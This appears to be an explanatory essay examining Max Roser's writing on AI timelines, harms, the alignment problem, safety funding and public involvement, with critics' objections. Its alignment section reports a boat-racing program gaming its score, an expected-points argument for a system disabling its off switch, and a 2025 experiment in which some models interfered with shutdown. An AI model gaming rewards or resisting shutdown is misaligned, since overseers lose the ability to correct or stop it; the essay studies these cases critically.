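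The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. This timeline was shorter than the 2023 survey's, though still long.

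In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

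The experts' 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it comes at all. Combined with their 80 percent chance of AGI this century, it gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050. Under the same assumption, they gave a 75 percent chance by 2065, so their overall even-chance date is probably closer to 2057. They were also forecasting what a panel will agree on, which may lag behind the technology. Questions of this type are easy to misreport. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an error, which the institute corrected, over the framing of an earlier question.

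The panel may have been too cautious about the near future. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

The Metaculus forecast has moved in both directions. It fell from 2040 in late 2022 to April 2030 by February 2025, then rose to June 2033 in October 2025. By October 2026 it was November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. The site's question about a "weakly general" system had a median of September 2027, about three years earlier. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), individual forecasters followed a similar path, mostly moving their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in early 2026.

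Cotra, who now works at METR, has also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026, and considered it much more likely within three to five years.

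Cotra defines full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed of progress. This milestone differs from the transformative AI in her 2020 study, so it does not replace her 2040 date. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

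The forecasts with the earliest dates are also about AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that all the forecasters at their organisation, the AI Futures Project, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Before this update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

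Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from different definitions. Automating AI research means automating one occupation, while the panel's AGI has to master all the non-physical ones. The forecasters also differ, since people who already believe that AI will soon be powerful are more likely to make a career of forecasting it. But they also follow the newest systems more closely than most of Grace's respondents did, and since 2023 the larger errors have come from underestimating AI progress.

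Roser's essay contains none of this. He wrote in an endnote that future updates would cover higher probabilities, but the copy that Our World in Data archived on November 25, 2025 still had the figures from 2022. It gave 2040 as the Metaculus forecast, although the community had already moved to 2033, and 2061 as the survey forecast, although Grace and colleagues had published a newer one of 2047.

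## Why does Roser want the public involved, and what do critics say?

Roser did not think the public should wait until experts agree on a date. In Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (December 2022), he argues from three premises to a conclusion:

1. The possible outcomes of powerful AI range from very good to catastrophic.
2. Work on making AI safe gets very little money compared with work on making it more powerful.
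3. A few entrepreneurs and engineers currently decide how this technology will change everyone's lives.
4. AI therefore needs public funding, public attention and public engagement.

The conclusion combines the democratic claim that people should have a say in a technology that will change their lives with the practical claim that AI will turn out better if they do. The third premise directly supports the democratic claim. The practical claim needs another premise, which Roser doesn't argue for, that an informed public would push for better decisions than the companies would make alone.

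Roser is vague about what public engagement means. He wants governments to fund safety research and more people to make a career of it, but he doesn't propose a law or regulator, or call for a halt to AI development. In an endnote, he writes that stopping would be very hard because countries around the world would have to agree to it and then find a way to carry it out.

The democratic claim doesn't depend on any forecast of human-level AI, because AI already influences decisions that people have reason to want a say in. Roser notes in his history of AI, which also appeared as the World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?*, that AI systems help determine who gets a loan, a job or welfare, and who gets out of jail.

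### Why the prospect is hard to take seriously

Roser gives three reasons why people dismiss the idea of a world transformed by AI. One is that they underestimate how fast technology can change the world. He gives the example of a family of hunter-gatherers from 20,000 years ago, who would be surprised to find themselves on a plane. He later developed this point in *Technology over the long run*.

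Another reason is that most people first met intelligent machines in films, so they react to the idea as they would to vampires, werewolves or zombies. The last reason is that people fail to see how large the changes could be, because a very different future is hard to picture. Roser introduces the concepts of human-level AI and transformative AI to help with this. He adds in an endnote that any detailed scenario needs many further assumptions about the world, and so tends to sound contrived or even silly.

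These reasons explain how people could dismiss a true claim, but they aren't evidence that the claim is true, since people also rightly dismiss false claims, such as that vampires exist. The evidence has to come from the trends and forecasts in Roser's other essays.

Wishful thinking could be a fourth reason. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who turns on the light, hoping that the shape in the dark is a pile of clothes, and sees a real creature, which represents AI. He thinks many people badly want to believe the creature is only clothes, and that others are spending a great deal of money to convince them. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has his own interest in people believing that AI is powerful.

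### The harms

Roser starts with harms that had already happened by 2022. People can misuse AI, for example to spread political disinformation or to watch whole populations. AI can also do damage when it fails. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities used a system that, as he describes it, falsely accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud. Many poor families suffered, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in 2021.

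This summary overstates the software's role. The software scored applications by risk, but officials demanded the money back, often all of it over a small mistake, and for years the courts let them. The software was flawed, but a better algorithm alone would not have prevented the scandal, because the institution using it was also harsh.

More powerful AI could do more harm. Roser names mass job losses, extreme concentrations of wealth and power, and surveillance that strengthens totalitarian governments. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, and the effect on jobs is still in dispute. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out three views: AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually or create new ones. Tawil notes that all three could happen at once and argues that governments should start acting now whichever is right, which is close to Roser's position on AI as a whole.

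Concern about concentrated power has become more common since 2022. Iyad Rahwan, who sat on the panel for the AI100 expert report on AI, discusses this concern, among other themes, in the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world*.

### How a system could escape control

Roser gives the most space to the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a powerful AI system pursue what people want and stay under their control. In his account, people give a system a goal, perhaps a very good one, and the system harms them while pursuing it because what they told it to do differs from what they wanted. He rejects the film version, in which a machine becomes self-aware and turns evil.

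A harmless case from 2016 shows the first step. Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by earning points. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored more than human players.

Roser argues that forbidding bad behaviour isn't enough, because developers can rule out any particular problem they foresee but can't foresee them all. He quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on "the impossibility of defining true human purposes correctly and completely."

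Another remedy is to switch the system off. Roser thinks this might fail too, because a powerful system would take into account that people could switch it off and that it couldn't reach its goal afterwards. For example, a system might get 100 points for reaching its goal, lose 5 for disabling the switch, and face a 10 percent chance of being switched off first if it leaves the switch alone. Its expected score is then 95 points if it disables the switch and 90 if it doesn't. A system that only maximises points will therefore disable the switch, even if it doesn't fear death or hate people.

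The argument assumes that the system loses little by disabling the switch. In the same sum, a loss of 15 points would be enough to make it leave the switch alone. The argument also assumes that the system plans ahead, knows about the switch, and places no value on obeying the people who use it. Roser writes that a powerful AI "will" try to avoid being switched off, but "may, unless its developers prevent it" would be more accurate. To prevent this, Russell has proposed building machines that are unsure what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it is doing something wrong. Roser cites Russell's book on the problem but leaves out this proposal.

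His account also simplifies how developers make today's systems. They train a language model on text and reward some of its answers, rather than writing a goal into it, and the model may learn something other than what they meant to reward. A developer could therefore choose the right goal and still end up with a system that pursues a different one. This makes the problem harder than in Roser's version, where the main difficulty is stating the goal.

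A 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade Research tests the part about switching off. The group gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of OpenAI's models interfered with the shutdown so that they could continue. They did so less often when explicitly told to allow it, but three still interfered in 100 runs each: codex-mini 12 times, o3 seven times and o4-mini once.

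This supports Roser's claim that a system can resist being switched off just because it is trying to finish a task. But the researchers set up the conflict on purpose, and they could always stop the models by other means. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people could lose control of an important system.

Roser points out that the worry is about as old as AI research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a task to a machine they can't interrupt must be sure the machine's goal is "the purpose which we really desire." Roser also quotes the computer scientist Alan Turing, who called the danger of machines thinking better than people "remote but not astronomically remote." Roser cites Turing's 1950 paper for this quote, but it comes from a 1951 radio talk.

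### How much money goes to safety?

Roser argues that safety work is neglected. He writes that in 2020 between $10 million and $50 million went to work on the alignment problem, while companies invested $153 billion in AI. Corporate investment was about 3,000 to 15,000 times as large, which is consistent with his "more than 2000-times."

Both figures are rough. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the first in a footnote to his book *The Precipice*, projecting it from Sebastian Farquhar's estimate for 2017. Roser doesn't explain what the $153 billion includes. The best-known statistics on corporate AI investment, from Stanford University's AI Index, combine private investment, share offerings, minority stakes, and mergers and acquisitions. If Roser's figure does the same, part of it is money companies spent on buying other companies, which doesn't fund new research. Comparing spending on alignment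 research with spending on other AI research would give a smaller ratio, though surely still a large one.

Spending on AI has risen enormously since then. Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, calls the construction of AI data centres the largest capital build-out in recorded history, and the companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. For alignment spending to be as large relative to that sum as it was to corporate investment in 2020, it would have to be between $65 million and $330 million a year.

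AI safety research may well get more than that, but the total is hard to estimate. AI companies now do much of this research themselves, and much of it also improves their products. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it both easier to control and easier to sell. Counting the cost as product development instead of safety research would change the ratio by a large factor.

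A ratio can't show how much safety research is enough, because that depends on how large the risk is and how much more researchers could achieve with more money. But Roser's comparison shows that in 2020 a small donor or government could have increased the field's budget substantially. He draws this conclusion when he tells readers that, because the field is neglected, each of them has a good chance of making a difference.

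### What Roser has said since

Roser was blunter in a social media thread in April 2023. He called the situation bad and wrote "I believe there is a chance" about the possibility that everyone dies. This wording could describe a risk of one in a thousand or one in two.

A month later, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind expressed a similar concern. They signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

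Roser's current view is unknown. Our World in Data's list of his articles runs to February 2026, and the last ones identifiably about AI are from March 2023. Since then he has written about subjects such as polio, extreme poverty and the end of forced labour. A few entries have no description, and the list doesn't cover talks or social media. His colleagues still write about AI. In December 2026, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler called for companies to publish their training computation, but Roser may not share that view.

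### How readers received the essays

The magazine Big Think carries two of Roser's essays, and the World Economic Forum reprinted the ones on the history of AI and on AI timelines. In its summary of the history essay, the Forum wrote that a transformative AI system will "likely" exist by 2040, and added "he predicts." But Roser was reporting Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 50 percent chance, not making a prediction of his own.

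Will Aldred posted excerpts from Our World in Data's *AI timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum the day the essay was published. The post reached a score of 101 and drew one comment, which called the site's articles and graphs on AI "great!" The critics below object to arguments like Roser's but were not replying to him.

### Does catastrophe distract from present harms?

In March 2023 about 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI (Fortune, 2023). Critics including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender answered that talk of future superintelligence distracts from the harm companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. The Decoder reported in October 2025 that some researchers consider the existential warnings exaggerated or even strategic, since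 a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

This objection applies less to Roser than to many others, because he discusses the Dutch scandal before alignment and writes that work on the whole range of AI's social harms lacks resources. Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. An outside body that could inspect AI systems and publish what went wrong could catch a biased benefits algorithm as well as a model that evades its controls. But attention and money are limited, and Roser gives far more space to a problem that had not yet harmed anyone than to the harms people were already suffering. Whether that is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and he offers no estimate.

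### Will AI spread slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. New abilities can appear quickly, but companies and public services need time to find uses for them, check that they are safe and reorganise their work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings. If AI follows this path, societies will have time to correct mistakes, and treating it as an emergency could lead to bad policy.

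This challenges Roser's urgency more than his conclusion. Even a slow technology can concentrate power and put people out of work, so the public would still have reason to want a say. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference talk published by AI as Normal Technology, says Narayanan and Kapoor's framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. Roser considered that possibility in 2023, so they disagree largely about how likely it is.

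Economists haven't settled whether AI will speed up growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of our lifetime, but considers both faster growth and "business as usual" possible. Average income in the United States kept growing at around 2 percent a year through the arrival of electricity, semiconductors and the internet.

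### Does Roser rely on too narrow a circle?

Three of the people Roser relies on have close ties to effective altruism. Ord helped to found the movement. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, when she made her forecast. Holden Karnofsky was a managing director there, and according to Clearer Thinking he now works at Anthropic, which puts him among the small group whose power worries Roser. Roser also shares an image with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the movement, whose essay *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* opens with hunter-gatherers who couldn't have imagined flight.

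People who share friends, funders and assumptions can make the same mistakes, and Roser doesn't tell readers about the connection. But his case doesn't rest on these three alone. The expert surveys drew on hundreds of researchers, and Wiener and Turing died long before the movement existed. Russell is less independent, because Open Philanthropy helped fund his research centre.

The three are not uniformly alarmist, either. An interviewer in *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* reminded Ord that his book had called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative." In July 2026 Ord told podcast host Rob Wiblin that AI research by machines probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. Roser's essay relies on this circle most for its estimate of funding, which nobody outside the circle was counting.

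### Would an involved public make AI safer?

Public attention can lead to bad decisions. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, after decades of public opposition, while it was still burning coal, which kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. The public can also be misinformed. Roser himself wrote in 2018 that most people believed the share of the world living in extreme poverty was rising, when it was falling. People who are wrong about something researchers have measured for decades can also be wrong about machines that don't exist yet.

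Roser would presumably answer that the public has to be informed as well as engaged, which is why he built a site full of data. Good data helps, but advocates can exaggerate what it shows. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found in a 2025 US poll that 5 percent of people supported the current unregulated development and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, presented the first figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That 95 percent wrongly includes people who are undecided or who want only light rules.

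The companies are not neutral judges either, since they profit from moving fast. In the Dutch scandal, outsiders did better than the experts in charge. Journalists and members of parliament exposed it after the tax authority and the courts had failed the families for years. But they were responding to harm that had already happened, whereas Roser fears a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. His practical claim is plausible for harms that people can see and recover from, but much less certain for loss of control.

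These objections don't refute the democratic claim, because people can have a right to a say even if they use it badly. But the claim also raises the question of who counts as the public. Roser writes about the future of humanity, but the leading companies are based in a handful of countries, and people in Lagos or Jakarta have no vote on a law passed in Washington.

The public may also lack influence over AI more than information about it. *The Means of Prediction* (2026) introduces a talk by the economist Maximilian Kasy at the Oxford Martin School, where Roser directs a research programme. Kasy argues that the choices of an "ownership class" have shaped AI so far. If he is right, people could understand AI well and still be unable to influence it.

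### Public attention since 2022

When Roser wrote the timelines essay in November 2022, hardly anyone outside the field discussed transformative AI. In *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, he wrote that debates about the climate, the economy or politics often didn't mention it at all, "not even in a footnote." The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) also describes dismissing language models as normal in 2022, and says that fewer people now need convincing that AI matters.

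Petitions have grown accordingly. The pause letter had about 1,100 prominent signatories in March 2023, while the Future of Life Institute lists about 134,000 signatures for its later statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In August 2026, Gates (2026) wrote in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* that AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice, and that planning had to start now. Roser had described the same range of outcomes and drawn the same conclusion almost four years earlier.

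Roser wanted the rest of society to take some of the decisions away from a small group of technologists, and people inside the industry have asked for outside help too. In July 2026 employees of AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list of signatories, akrolsmir (2026) counts 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Among all the signatories, 267 signed anonymously.

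Attention to AI has grown less than these examples suggest. Bregman complains that when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, no major news site put the story on its front page. Attention also hasn't always changed what companies do. The Decoder concluded that the 2023 pause letter made headlines and started a debate but had no effect on the industry's pace.
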